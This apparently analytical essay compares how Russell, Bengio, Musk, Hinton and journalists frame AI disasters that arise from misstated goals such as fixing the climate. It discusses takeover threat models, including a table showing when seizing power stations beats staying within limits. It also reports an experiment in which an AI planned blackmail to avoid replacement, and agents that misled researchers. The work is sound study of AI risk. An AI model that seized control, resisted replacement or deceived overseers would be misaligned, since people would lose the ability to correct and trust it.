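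The toy case also treats humanity as one person with one answer, but people would disagree. If the machine proposed to use up a quarter of the oxygen, people in Rotterdam might accept headaches for the sake of the oceans, while people in La Paz would have to leave their homes. Russell lists several such difficulties, including what to do about the preferences of evil people and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. He also asks whether a machine should serve people as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. That question would arise in the ocean case because many of the people who would benefit from healthier seas haven't been born.

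Russell writes that researchers would need to rebuild each area of AI without the assumption of a known objective. He is less hopeful about making everyone use the result, since a villain could deploy an unsafe system anyway, and people have never managed to stop malicious software. Air Mail's *The View from Here* describes his remedy as a relatively straightforward change in approach and adds that "no one much listened". Russell's own list of open problems suggests that the change, though straightforward to describe, would be very hard to make.

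### Four parts of Russell's point

Russell uses the ocean example to make a point with four parts. A retelling that omits any of them can still be a good story, but readers will learn a different lesson from it.

The goal is good, and the people who set it sincerely want to save the oceans, as most people do. If a retelling gives the machine to a greedy company or a mad scientist, readers can conclude that they would be safe with nicer people in charge.

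The harm comes from an omission, not from malice. At the end of the World Economic Forum interview, Russell again dismisses the movie plot in which machines decide they hate people. But in both the interview and the film, he also says that machines certain of their objective behave in a "psychopathic" way, which makes the distinction harder to remember. He seems to mean they are indifferent to everything else, but many people will think of cruelty.

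Greater ability makes the problem worse, because a weak machine told to fix ocean acidification would never find the catalyst. In the slides for one talk, Russell wrote of machines with fixed objectives, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He doesn't say this in the TED-Ed film, and viewers could easily think that a smarter machine would have noticed the problem and stopped.

Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure of its goal. In the same slides, he wrote that with such a machine, better AI would lead to a better outcome. Without this remedy, readers would naturally conclude from the story that people should word their requests more carefully or not build the machine at all, and Russell rejects both conclusions.

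## Other researchers and public figures on climate goals since 2023

Within six months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work had made such systems possible, were warning that later ones might escape people's control. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, published a long essay about it that May. Both have described an AI that deals with climate change by getting rid of people. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has also described an AI that gets rid of people for the planet's sake, but for a quite different reason.

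### A job people want AI to do

The climate was an obvious choice of goal because people who build AI kept saying that AI would help with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed fixing the climate among the triumphs he expected from AI in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*. Hinton had made more modest claims in a television interview, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). He said AI would help people design materials for more efficient solar cells and would be "tremendously useful in understanding climate change". He hadn't signed that March's open letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because he thought nobody would stop developing something so useful. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, which introduces another interview with him, also lists combating climate change among the benefits of AI.

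These hopes involve two different kinds of system. A program that predicts how a new material will behave in a solar cell has no climate objective and couldn't decide to remove anybody. The climate example needs a system that takes on the whole problem and has the power to act. Altman's goal could mean either, so a listener can easily go from thinking about a laboratory tool to thinking about a machine in charge of the atmosphere without noticing the change.

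Climate goals also come with numbers. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and governments set targets for emissions and temperature. Someone could give a machine one of these targets as its objective, but nobody has a comparable figure for a good life.

### Bengio's virus

Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build something as intelligent. He also assumes that a computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies had learned and read most of the internet. From these assumptions he argues that somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals, and that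 it would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

Bengio illustrates this last claim with a climate example. People ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that "decimates the human population". He says this happens because the instructions were "not clear enough on what harm meant" and because people are "actually the main obstacle to fixing the climate crisis". He later repeated the example to the Canadian broadcaster Global News, whose reporter introduced it by comparing a poorly defined goal to the monkey's paw.

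The claim is nearly true by definition. If "potentially rogue" only means that a system could do terrible harm, then any very powerful system without a guarantee against harm qualifies. Bengio admits that the harm may never happen, but argues that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough and that a large difference in power could magnify a slight error in its goals. The argument therefore depends on the virus example to persuade readers that the possibility of harm is worth worrying about.

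Bengio's wording suggests that the people in his story did mention harm, or at least meant to rule it out, which makes the story subtler than Russell's examples. Suppose they told the machine not to kill or injure anybody. A virus that made people infertile would obey that rule, and over a century it would shrink the population as thoroughly as a deadly one. If they then ruled out infertility too, they would be in the position of Russell's passenger correcting his self-driving car, and would have to think of the next plan before the machine found it.

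The virus is a poor plan for limiting climate change. If it killed a tenth of the population, which is what "decimate" originally meant, and everyone else lived as before, emissions would fall by about a tenth. Carbon dioxide would build up only slightly more slowly, and warming would continue until net emissions were close to zero. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough comparison. It kept a large share of humanity at home in 2020, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by only about 5 per cent, and most of the fall had disappeared a year later. A machine that judged plans by their effect on the climate would have to kill nearly everyone or replace the power stations, and replacing them would make the virus unnecessary.

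Bengio might call people an obstacle because they resist efforts to cut emissions, rather than because they cause them. People vote against fuel taxes, object to wind farms and keep coal mines open to protect jobs. A machine that saw people as an obstacle in this sense wouldn't need to kill them, since it could persuade them or take over the decisions. Bengio doesn't say which sense he means. He uses the phrase "main obstacle" in his own explanation, not as a mistaken belief of the machine's, so a pessimistic reader could take it as his judgment of humanity.

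Bengio uses the climate story to illustrate a badly stated request. Later in the essay, he separately discusses harmful subgoals. A subgoal is something a system tries to achieve because it helps with the goal people gave it. One of his examples is an AI that turns most of the planet into a giant computer to help it reach another goal, much as in Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis. Another is a military AI that is told to destroy an enemy's computer networks and identifies the enemy's people as obstacles.

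He also gives a real example of a misspecified objective, the corporation. Society wants useful goods and services without harm, but because that is hard to enforce, it tells companies to maximise profit while respecting the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine, because the fine costs less than the pollution earns them. The ocean machine similarly depletes oxygen when the penalty for doing so is too small. Companies can also lobby to change the law, which the machines in the wish stories don't do.

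Bengio's version keeps three of the four parts of Russell's point: the goal is good, the machine has no malice, and greater ability makes it more dangerous. Only the remedy differs, because Bengio thinks the safest AI would have "no agency at all" and would understand the world scientifically without acting in it. He cites Russell's book in the essay but doesn't present the virus as Russell's story, so he is disagreeing with Russell rather than misreading him.

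If someone asked an AI without agency about the climate, it could only describe possible plans. The virus might be among them, but a person would have to choose it. This protects people from the accident in Bengio's example, but not from someone who reads about the virus and decides to use it.

### Musk on people who want humanity to end

Bengio writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one deliberately, with the goal of destroying humanity. Very few people now want to do this and hardly any of them could, but he fears that a published recipe and cheap hardware would give them the ability.

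Musk made a related argument on 31 October 2023 in an interview with the comedian Joe Rogan, shortly before flying to Britain for the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Wright (2023) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk said some environmentalists are "extinctionists" who see humanity as a plague on the Earth. If they programmed an AI, he said, its "utility function" (in effect, its objective) "will be the extinction of humanity". According to The Star (2023), Musk said his fears came from a sense that the environmental movement had "gone too far".

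Musk's example of an extinctionist was Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whom the *New York Times* had interviewed the year before. Knight believes the best thing people can do for the planet is stop having children. Musk suggested that an AI could reach Knight's conclusion that a world of eight billion people would be better with none, and "engineer that outcome".

In Musk's story, nobody has left anything out of the objective. The extinctionist wants people gone and says so, and the machine carries out his wish. He passes Wiener's test because he really does desire the purpose he puts into the machine. In *Human Compatible*, by contrast, a machine whose only objective is to save energy achieves the anti-natalists' goal by accident, and nobody involved shares their views.

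Musk's example still partly has the King Midas problem, though. Knight, whose movement has the word "voluntary" in its name, wants people to choose to have no children. He doesn't want a machine to get rid of them. If somebody gave an AI his goal but left out the condition that people choose, Knight would also get something he never asked for.

Musk described at least two ways the danger could arise. An extinctionist might set the objective on purpose. He also said that the "biggest danger" was people programming an AI "implicitly" to believe that it should try to end humanity, and that we should take care not to make AI "accidentally anti-human". The second is more interesting because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If the people who build a system think humanity does more harm than good, the system might pick up that attitude as a learned goal, even though nobody wrote it down.

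The evidence Musk offered doesn't show that this is happening. He said that Knight's philosophy was prevalent in San Francisco, and that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. If the test was fair, it showed a political slant in what the chatbot would write. That is a reasonable complaint, but favoring Biden isn't evidence of wanting human extinction. Musk also used the word "extinctionists" very loosely, applying it to many people who had never heard of Knight. In the same interview he blamed a "mind virus" for the state of downtown San Francisco and, in the remarks that NBC DFW reported, agreed with Rogan that it was a "death cult" and said it was "essentially the extinctionists".

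Musk ended by comparing superintelligent AI to a magic genie that grants wishes, and said that such stories don't usually end well for whoever let the genie out of the bottle. The comparison fits Russell's argument much better than Musk's own. The wisher in a genie story gets into trouble because he worded his wish badly, while Musk mainly feared that a bad person would get AI to do what they wanted.

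Musk's version keeps only one of the four parts of Russell's point, the one about ability, since an extinctionist with a weak machine is no great threat. The goal or the builders' attitudes are bad from the start, so the natural remedy is to have different people build the system. Russell gives his machines noble goals to prevent that conclusion. But Musk didn't claim to be retelling Russell, and his worry deserves its own answer. Russell's assistance game offers part of one. A machine that served everybody's preferences would count Knight's wish for a planet without people, but also the wishes of eight billion people who want to stay. This helps only if the builder chooses to make such a machine, which an extinctionist wouldn't do.

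Musk was more optimistic than the headlines suggested. He told Rogan that AI would most likely turn out well, though this was not certain, and that some kind of regulatory oversight might help. The Star added that many experts consider such warnings overblown.

### Hinton's trip to the airport

When Hinton began warning about AI in May 2023, he compared its danger to that of climate change. He told Reuters that he didn't want to devalue climate change, but that AI might end up being more urgent. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), he said people at least know what to do about the climate, which is to "just stop burning carbon", while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

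"Stop burning carbon" would be a bad instruction for a machine because it doesn't specify that people should still be alive, warm and fed afterwards. Hinton was talking to people, who didn't need to be told this.

Hinton used the example of a trip to the airport to explain to PBS why an AI might seek power. If you give an AI the goal of getting you there and let it create subgoals, it will work out that it first needs to get you a taxi. It will also work out that getting more control helps with almost everything people ask for. Hinton worries that an AI with a reasonable goal will therefore start by gathering power.

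A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work for a climate goal. Suppose a machine told to lower carbon dioxide has a 30 per cent chance of success if it stays within the limits people set, and a 90 per cent chance if it controls the world's power stations. If it tries to seize them and fails, people switch it off and it achieves nothing. If the attempt has probability q of working, trying gives the machine an overall chance of 0.9q, which is better than 0.3 whenever q is more than one third.

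| Probability of seizing control (q) | Chance of reaching the goal by trying | Chance by staying within limits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 30% | Stay within limits |
| 0.3 | 27% | 30% | Stay within limits |
| 0.5 | 45% | 30% | Try |
| 0.8 | 72% | 30% | Try |

A capable machine misbehaves where a weak one with exactly the same objective does not. The figures would be the same for a machine told to cure cancer or run the railways, provided that control helped it as much. The problem also doesn't depend on a badly stated objective. A machine told to lower carbon dioxide while keeping everybody alive and well could still do better by taking over the power stations, which need not kill anyone but would mean people were no longer in charge.

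### Two climate machines in 2026

Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* reports on an interview Hinton gave *The Atlantic* in the autumn of 2026, after he had taken part in a closed-door briefing for US lawmakers. He thought Congress had about a year to introduce proper safety measures. In the interview, he imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might work out that eliminating people would be an efficient way to do it. A more intelligent one might understand that the request was meant to make the world better for people, but it could still create subgoals of its own that might put people at risk.

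Removing people would satisfy Hinton's request more easily than the one in Russell's newspaper article, because Hinton's system only has to reduce the amount of carbon dioxide, while Russell's had to restore the preindustrial level. The oceans and plants now absorb roughly half of what people emit each year. If emissions stopped, they would keep absorbing carbon dioxide for a long time, so the level in the air would slowly fall. That could meet Hinton's goal if any reduction is enough.

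Hinton's first machine is nevertheless hard to believe in. It can defeat humanity but fails to infer that people who want less carbon dioxide also want to stay alive. Ordinary chatbots already make this inference. Mitchell's objection about common sense applies more strongly to Hinton's version than to Russell's, because Hinton attributes the disaster to the machine's limited intelligence.

But Hinton told *The Atlantic* that people might be safer if an AI were more intelligent and its main concern were their well-being. He said of current systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." This is close to Russell's reply to his critics that a machine can know what people want and still not act on it. If Hinton is right about what today's systems care about, his second machine could be just as deadly as the first, even though it would know what people want.

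Hinton's example is therefore about both bad instructions and subgoals. Like Russell's, it involves a good goal and no malice. But where Russell claims that greater ability makes things worse, Hinton thinks more intelligence reduces the problem of reading requests literally and worsens the pursuit of control. That seems a fair description of what has happened since 2019, when nobody could ask a machine what it thought a request meant. At least one press account, by the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, includes the subgoals and the pursuit of control but omits Hinton's point that a more intelligent machine might understand what people meant.

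Hinton has also used real incidents to make the case. According to SlashGear's *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'*, he told state legislators in Chicago about an experiment in which researchers gave an AI a fictional company's emails. The AI found out that an engineer who was about to replace it with another system was having an affair, and it planned to blackmail him. The experiment was staged, but it is better evidence of self-preservation for legislators than an imaginary climate machine, because a real system produced the plan without being told to. For *The Atlantic*, Hinton cited the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents tasked with exploiting a software weakness worked together and tried to mislead researchers.

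Hinton sometimes leaves the human request out of his warnings. In an interview with Channel 4 News, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa summarises, he warned that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its own goals, and that it could create new viruses like the one behind COVID-19. Bengio's example also includes the obstacle and the virus, but in Hinton's warning nobody has asked the AI for anything, so better instructions wouldn't help.

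### A machine that cares

Hinton wants developers to make AI care about people by building in "maternal instincts". Egan (2025) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton made this proposal at an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways round any restraint. The only case he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother with her baby.

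An AI with maternal instincts would presumably reject both plans in Hinton's climate example. Hinton also said that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. By the same reasoning as in Russell's coffee example, a machine that cares about people would resist becoming one that doesn't, because it could then no longer look after them.

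The weakness of Hinton's proposal is that an AI could care about people without doing what they say. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. An AI that loved people and was sure it knew what was good for them might cut carbon dioxide by taking away their cars, and it would have no obvious reason to give them back when people objected. Russell's machine is supposed to remain unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to ask, but Hinton's proposal, as he describes it, includes nothing equivalent.

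Hinton and Bengio also disagree about how human an AI should be, although Hinton commented on a draft of Bengio's essay. Bengio wants developers to avoid giving AI a survival instinct and says that such systems "should not be like us at all". Hinton expects any capable system with goals to try to stay alive even if nobody gave it that instinct, so he would rather add a second human instinct to restrain the first. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company and spoke at the same conference as Hinton, rejected trying to instil human values in AI and preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI.

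Hinton said in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into a machine. More than a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still described the idea as theoretical, with no demonstrated technical solution.

His more practical proposal, made to *The Atlantic*, was for governments to set up independent bodies to assess advanced AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medicines. An assessor could ask a climate machine for its plans and reject it if they included removing people. This would catch Hinton's first machine, which misinterprets its goal without detecting the error. It might miss the second, which could predict the answer the assessor wanted.

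## How reviews, news stories, explainers and cartoons changed the point

Journalists and reviewers began retelling Russell's examples as soon as *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. Some had read the book or interviewed him, while others were explaining AI in general and never mentioned him.

Web searches turned up twelve retellings, including interviews, reviews, a news explainer, a law article, a joke paper and a reader's comment under a cartoon. They aren't a representative sample, so they can show that a change happened but not how common it is. All of them are in English, and searches for Russell's name mostly find people who credit him. None is a lesson plan or a video, and in the best-known video, the TED-Ed film, Russell tells the story himself.

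### Two interviews with Russell

The most faithful retelling is NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, an interview by Damian Whitworth for *The Times*, apparently from early 2022. Whitworth writes that people might use an AI to fight ocean acidification and find that it uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. He explains that a machine built Russell's way would first ask about people's preferences on oxygen, and that the danger comes from a machine's competence rather than hatred of people. He keeps all four parts of Russell's point: the goal is good, the harm comes from something the goal leaves out, greater ability makes the harm worse, and the remedy is a machine that is unsure of its goal.

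Whitworth slightly changes Russell's point about the off switch. He writes that designers must make the machine always allow people to turn it off, and the World Socialist Movement gives much the same account in its summary of the Reith Lectures. Russell argues that nobody has to add that rule, because a machine that is unsure what people want already has a reason to accept being switched off.

Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for the same newspaper in late 2019, quotes most of the book's cancer and ocean passages, including the "Oops" after each. He is less exact about the remedy, reporting that the machine's goal would be "Be helpful to humans", that it would constantly ask questions, and that it would happily switch itself off if it suddenly started killing people. Russell's machine would stop only if it had some reason to think it was doing harm, and it would ask only when the answer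 was worth the trouble. But Fortson's readers would still learn that Russell had a remedy and roughly what it was.

David Leslie, who reviewed Russell's book for *Nature*, kept the ocean example but used it against Russell. He struggled to see any intelligence in a robot that would suffocate everybody to repair the sea, which is close to Mitchell's objection about common sense.

### A climate machine on the radio

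Reporters could take the climate example from Russell himself. He gave a version on BBC Radio 4 at about the time the book came out, and Wells reported it for the website Inverse in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* In this version, a climate control system has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and works out that the easiest way is to get rid of everybody. Russell added that if people forbid the system to kill anyone, it may convince them to have fewer children, which would eventually leave no people.

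This version combines the machine in Russell's newspaper article with the energy-saving machine in his book. It is more instructive than either alone, because listeners hear an example of a sensible rule failing.

Wells keeps the idea of an accident, and according to the line under her headline, the machines aren't trying to kill us. But she describes the second plan as a way to reach the same "zero-human goal". The system's actual goal is a certain level of carbon dioxide, and eliminating people is only a means of reaching it. The slip is small, but a reader who took it literally would think the machine was trying to get rid of people.

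Wells also leaves out Russell's remedy. Instead, she lists Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and treats the climate example as a catch-22, in which climate change and its cure both harm people. But people don't face that choice, because they can lower carbon dioxide without getting rid of anybody. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell called Asimov's laws illogical and unworkable when the European Union asked him whether they could become real law.

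Her other suggestion is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 290-page report on values for designers. The IEEE Global Initiative brought together experts from many cultures to write it, then asked more experts to edit their work. Such a report may well make engineers more careful, but if somebody turned it into a machine's objective, it would still be an incomplete list, despite its length.

### Paperclips instead of oceans

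Two reviewers used Bostrom's paperclip maker to explain Russell's argument. One wrote Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a long and mostly admiring blog post from January 2020. The reviewer thought Russell had made the dangers of superintelligence sound normal by mentioning the weird scenarios without dwelling on them. Many of the book's examples involve Robbie, a robot butler that shops and books appointments for a woman named Harriet, so four sentences about the oceans may not have stood out.

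The review describes the remedy in more detail than any of the other retellings. In its example, you ask a robot for paperclips and it starts making them out of your dog. You shout and lunge for the off switch. The robot doesn't know what it has done wrong, but it treats your lunge as evidence that carrying on would be worse than stopping, so it keeps still.

The reviewer also repeats the book's example of how hard it is to choose a robot's starting assumptions. The robot's owner values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered such a pattern couldn't learn it, but one that considered every possible pattern would learn only what she wanted at a single minute of a single night. Russell uses paperclips himself here, so reviewers weren't the only source of them.

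Prospect's review of the Reith Lectures mixes Bostrom's and Russell's ideas more thoroughly. It describes Bostrom's machine pulling the Earth apart to make paperclips, and the next sentence introduces Russell's warning that a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective "stops at nothing". A reader would naturally assume that Russell had been talking about paperclips. Pinker's complaint that such scenarios are idiotic follows immediately.

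The same review has a better example from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. A company asks a machine to sell more IVF, and the machine encourages people to put off having children so that more of them will need it. Rahwan thought a human would have to be very villainous to think of this, but the people who built the machine might never know about the plan. The machine doesn't need to be superintelligent, and one can imagine a company making the request tomorrow.

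Replacing the ocean example with paperclips removes the good goal. Anyone might ask an AI to save the oceans, but hardly anyone would give it unlimited power to make paperclips, so readers can blame the disaster on a silly request. Bostrom deliberately chose a trivial goal, which suits his argument but not Russell's, because Russell was answering people who thought a nobler goal would be safe.

Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, avoids this by starting with the goal of world peace. The machine launches every nuclear weapon because there can be no war without people. If you forbid it to make peace by destroying all life, it might put everyone in suspended animation, lobotomise them or control their minds. You could keep adding restrictions indefinitely. Torres doesn't mention Russell, but this is the same argument as the one about the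 fish and the seaweed.

Torres also makes the good point that a machine thinking a million times as fast as a person would have about two years to think in the minute it took someone to reach the off switch.

The paperclip story influences even Torres's better examples. Torres's machine for curing cancer turns the whole planet into research laboratories, as Bostrom's machine turns it into paperclips. In Russell's version, the cancer machine gives people tumours because it needs them as test subjects. Whether or not Torres knew that version, Torres's example follows Bostrom's plot instead, in which the machine needs only the space and materials.

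The Week's *AI: The worst-case scenario*, an explainer from mid-2023, tells the two stories one after the other. In the first, the paperclip machine eliminates people when they try to stop it. In the second, which the explainer calls "more plausible", an AI has to solve climate change and concludes that the "fastest way" to stop emissions is to wipe out humanity. Solving climate change is certainly a more plausible request than making paperclips. The plan also suits the AI's purpose better than the one in Russell's newspaper article, because this AI aims only to stop emissions. But its conclusion depends heavily on speed, which nobody in the story asked for.

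Somebody on a web forum combined the climate example with the paperclip story, joking that asking AI to solve global warming would either achieve nothing or turn people into carbon-neutral paperclips.

A reader of Doug Savage's cartoon *Problem Solver* distinguished an AI that gets rid of people because they cause the problem from one that does so because they are in the way of another goal, and did so more clearly than most professional writers do. Savage files the cartoon under both "Climate Change" and "Skynet", and it prompted a comment that an AI might solve the climate problem by dealing with the people behind it. The reader compared this to clearing a forest so that no trees can fall, whereas the paperclip machine clears the forest to make steel trees.

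A retelling can even leave out the machine. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who thinks Bostrom's story becomes compelling as a fable about the people who make AI, who are themselves using up the world's resources for a single purpose. This is a fair criticism of the AI industry, but it makes human obsession the danger, whereas the people in Russell's story are sensible and still end up with a disaster.

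### When people become the problem

*Back to Square One* (April 2021) reverses Russell's meaning. It is a joke paper about AlphaChute, a program that plays Chutes and Ladders, a children's board game in which players make no decisions. Machine learning papers sometimes end with a statement of their broader impact. According to this paper's statement, running AlphaChute has warmed up the office, and running it for long enough would produce enough heat to eradicate *Homo sapiens*, "known to be the primary cause of global warming". Still more heat could ignite the atmosphere and solve climate change permanently.

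Getting rid of people is what goes wrong in Russell's newspaper example, but here it is presented as the plan's benefit. The plan solves the problem only in the sense that nobody would be left to suffer from it. It is otherwise absurd, because it uses heat to fight warming, and a machine that checked the temperature would reject it.

The joke is partly about bad retellings. The paper gives a "half-remembered advertisement" for Bostrom's book as its source for the paperclip maker, and says people ramble incoherently about the idea at parties.

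A team at RAND, an American research organisation, treated climate change as a weapon an AI might use, rather than a problem it had been asked to fix. One of the team's scientists explains in Scientific American that they assumed an AI would try to exterminate people, and asked how it might do so by exploiting nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that success would be very hard but not completely out of the question.

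Savage's readers came closer to the plot in which a machine passes judgment on humanity. The reader who wrote about the forest suggested that an AI might see climate change as a symptom and "having too many humans" as the underlying problem. In another comment, a reader wrote that only living things have a problem with climate change, so an AI might disinfect the planet, and compared this to C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, where getting rid of all organic life is supposed to end disease and death. Disinfecting the planet would remove everyone who suffers from climate change, whether or not they caused it, much as the machine in Russell and Norvig's textbook ends suffering by ending the human race.

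"Disinfect" sounds like the language of people who call humanity a disease of the planet, although the comment applied the word to all life. A critic could object that the altered climate story spreads this idea by inviting readers to agree with the machine. That objection doesn't appear in any of the twelve retellings, and it doesn't seem to have been published elsewhere. Musk came closest when he complained about people who see humanity as a plague, but he was attacking environmentalists.

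The objection would have some force, because a story in which "humans" are the problem treats eight billion people as a single cause, although a farmer in Chad is responsible for hardly any carbon dioxide.

The omission can be described without a story, using two scores that the paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) compares. For a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, G_H(π) is how well it does by the human objective, and G_S(π) is how well it does by the criterion that people specified. The fatal plan in Russell's examples has an excellent G_S and a terrible G_H, and nothing in the machine has malfunctioned. When a storyteller says that the AI has decided humans are the problem, readers add a third score, for the machine's own opinion of people, and the difference between the first two then hardly seems to matter.

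Russell's own wording rules out such an opinion. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says machines built on the standard model are told only to optimise the objective, and that if this isn't good for human beings, "the standard model doesn't care".

### The twelve compared

The last column lists which of the four parts of Russell's point each retelling keeps, even in a simplified form.

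| Date | Retelling | Goal given to the AI | How people come to harm | Russell credited? | Parts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2019 | Wells | Restore carbon dioxide to its old level | The AI removes them or persuades them to have fewer children | Yes | Good goal, omission, ability |
| Late 2019 | Fortson | Reverse ocean acidification; cure cancer | They suffocate; they get tumours | Yes | All four |
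| Jan. 2020 | Slate Star Codex | Make paperclips | The AI attacks anyone who interferes | For the remedy | Omission, ability, remedy |
| Apr. 2021 | *Back to Square One* | Solve climate change | Heat kills them | No | None |
| Dec. 2021 | New Statesman | Get more clicks | Their views become more extreme | Yes | Omission |
| Dec. 2021 | Prospect | Make paperclips; sell IVF | The AI takes them apart; it talks them into delaying children | For the argument and remedy | Omission, ability, remedy |
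| Early 2022 | NZ Herald | Fight ocean acidification; cure cancer | They suffocate; they get tumours | Yes | All four |
| June 2022 | World Socialist Movement | No example | No example | Yes | Omission, remedy |
| Aug. 2022 | Torres | Bring world peace; cure cancer; make paperclips | Nuclear war; the AI takes over the planet | No | Good goal, omission, ability |
| Mid-2023 | The Week | Solve climate change; make paperclips | The AI eliminates them | On other points only | Good goal, omission, ability |
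| 2025 | Druzin and colleagues | End suffering; make children smile; make paperclips | The AI ends the human race; it sews smiles onto babies | For the suffering example | Good goal, omission, ability |
| Undated | Reader's comment on Savage | Solve climate change | The AI treats them as the underlying problem | No | Good goal |

Five of the seven pieces about Russell keep some version of the remedy, a machine that would check first, but none of the five pieces on other subjects does. Torres instead wants strict regulation or a complete halt to research on human-level AI, and Druzin and colleagues want international regulation. Someone who reads the story in a general explainer will learn that a worthy request could be fatal, but probably won't learn that anybody has proposed such a machine.

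Only two of the twelve pieces, both interviews for *The Times*, tell the ocean-acidification story, while four have an AI working on the climate. Russell was telling both stories in 2019, so these counts don't show that the simpler climate story replaced the ocean one. Paperclips have done more to displace it. All five pieces that aren't about Russell mention them, as do two of the seven that are.

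There is less evidence that storytellers turn the machine into a judge of humanity. The joke paper and the comments under the cartoon come close, but the journalists mostly don't. The AI in The Week "decides" to extinguish humanity, but only as a method of reaching its goal. The next sentence quotes Tom Chivers, who has written a book about the threat from AI, saying that such a machine does exactly what you wanted, though not in the way you wanted. "What you asked for" would have been more accurate, but the lesson is still about how a machine carries out wishes.

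A writer can understand the argument and still attribute malice to the machine. The Slate Star Codex reviewer describes the paperclip machine as "maliciously misinterpreting" its instructions so that it can make uselessly tiny paperclips. Druzin and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They insist that the machine has no aim of annihilating humanity, but they attribute the harm to "a lack of proper understanding of context". That explanation fits a machine that sews permanent smiles onto newborn babies because it has to make children smile, but not Russell's machines, which may understand the context perfectly well and have no reason to act on it.

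There doesn't seem to be any survey of the public that shows how far the climate plot has spread. The Week cites a 2022 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment was 1 in 10, and Torres cites one on when human-level machines will arrive, but neither covers how people picture the disaster.

### Why the story changes

Films are an obvious cause, and Russell has tried to resist their influence. Fortson reports that Russell won't give an interview until the journalist promises not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson admits that his own newspaper had just put one beside a review of the book. A film director once asked Russell to help with a story in which a heroic programmer saves humanity by outwitting an AI. Russell said he couldn't help because no human could be that clever.

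Even Whitworth compares the robot he describes, which wrecks a café to get a latte, to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills four astronauts because it sees them as a threat to the mission. HAL and the climate machine both have a reason to target people, which the ocean machine lacks.

Films also affect how people expect humanity's end to look. Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, an AFP explainer from 2023, says that Hollywood's rules require a sudden, immense and dramatic disaster. It contrasts this with the philosopher Huw Price's suggestion that our species might simply come to an end with no successor. Russell's machine that persuades people to have fewer children would take generations to end humanity, with almost nothing to film. Of the twelve retellings, only Wells's includes it, and she was reporting what Russell had just said on the radio.

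Space limits explain only some of the change. Whitworth tells the ocean story in 36 words, and The Week tells its climate story in 27. Whitworth takes only another 19 words to add that Russell's machine would ask about the oxygen first, which is short enough for most editors to include. The ocean story does need more background, because readers have to know what acidification is and accept the idea of the catalyst, whereas they already know that people cause emissions.

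Some explainers go further and leave out the request. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a feared pathway in which an AI builds stronger versions of itself and, if it is misaligned with human goals, acts against people before they can contain it. This pathway doesn't involve a badly worded wish like Midas's, so readers have to guess why the AI is misaligned.

The most important cause is probably that people really do produce the carbon dioxide, so there seems to be a reason for the climate machine to remove them. A listener may then see its conclusion as a discovery about humanity rather than the result of an instruction its makers forgot to give. Nobody thinks the ocean machine is right to use up the oxygen, because the people who suffocate are plainly victims of an oversight.

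A different goal shows how misleading this is. People also cause traffic jams, and a sufficiently powerful machine that had to end them could do so by getting rid of all the drivers. Hardly anyone would take that as a judgment on drivers, but the climate version sounds like a judgment on people because many people already feel guilty about the climate.

### A pH reading and the sea

None of the twelve retellings uses the story to argue against giving ecosystems a value of their own in an AI's goals. Someone who heard only the altered story might still conclude that an AI that values nature for its own sake is dangerous, because it would sacrifice people for the planet. Torres argues almost the opposite, calling superintelligent AI an environmental danger because it could destroy the whole biosphere. Torres wants a protest movement against it modelled on Extinction Rebellion.

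Russell's examples wouldn't support the argument anyway, because his machines' objectives are a pH reading and a carbon dioxide reading, not the good of nature. A dead sea at the right pH would meet the ocean machine's objective as well as a living one would. In Russell's later versions, that machine's next plan poisons all the fish.

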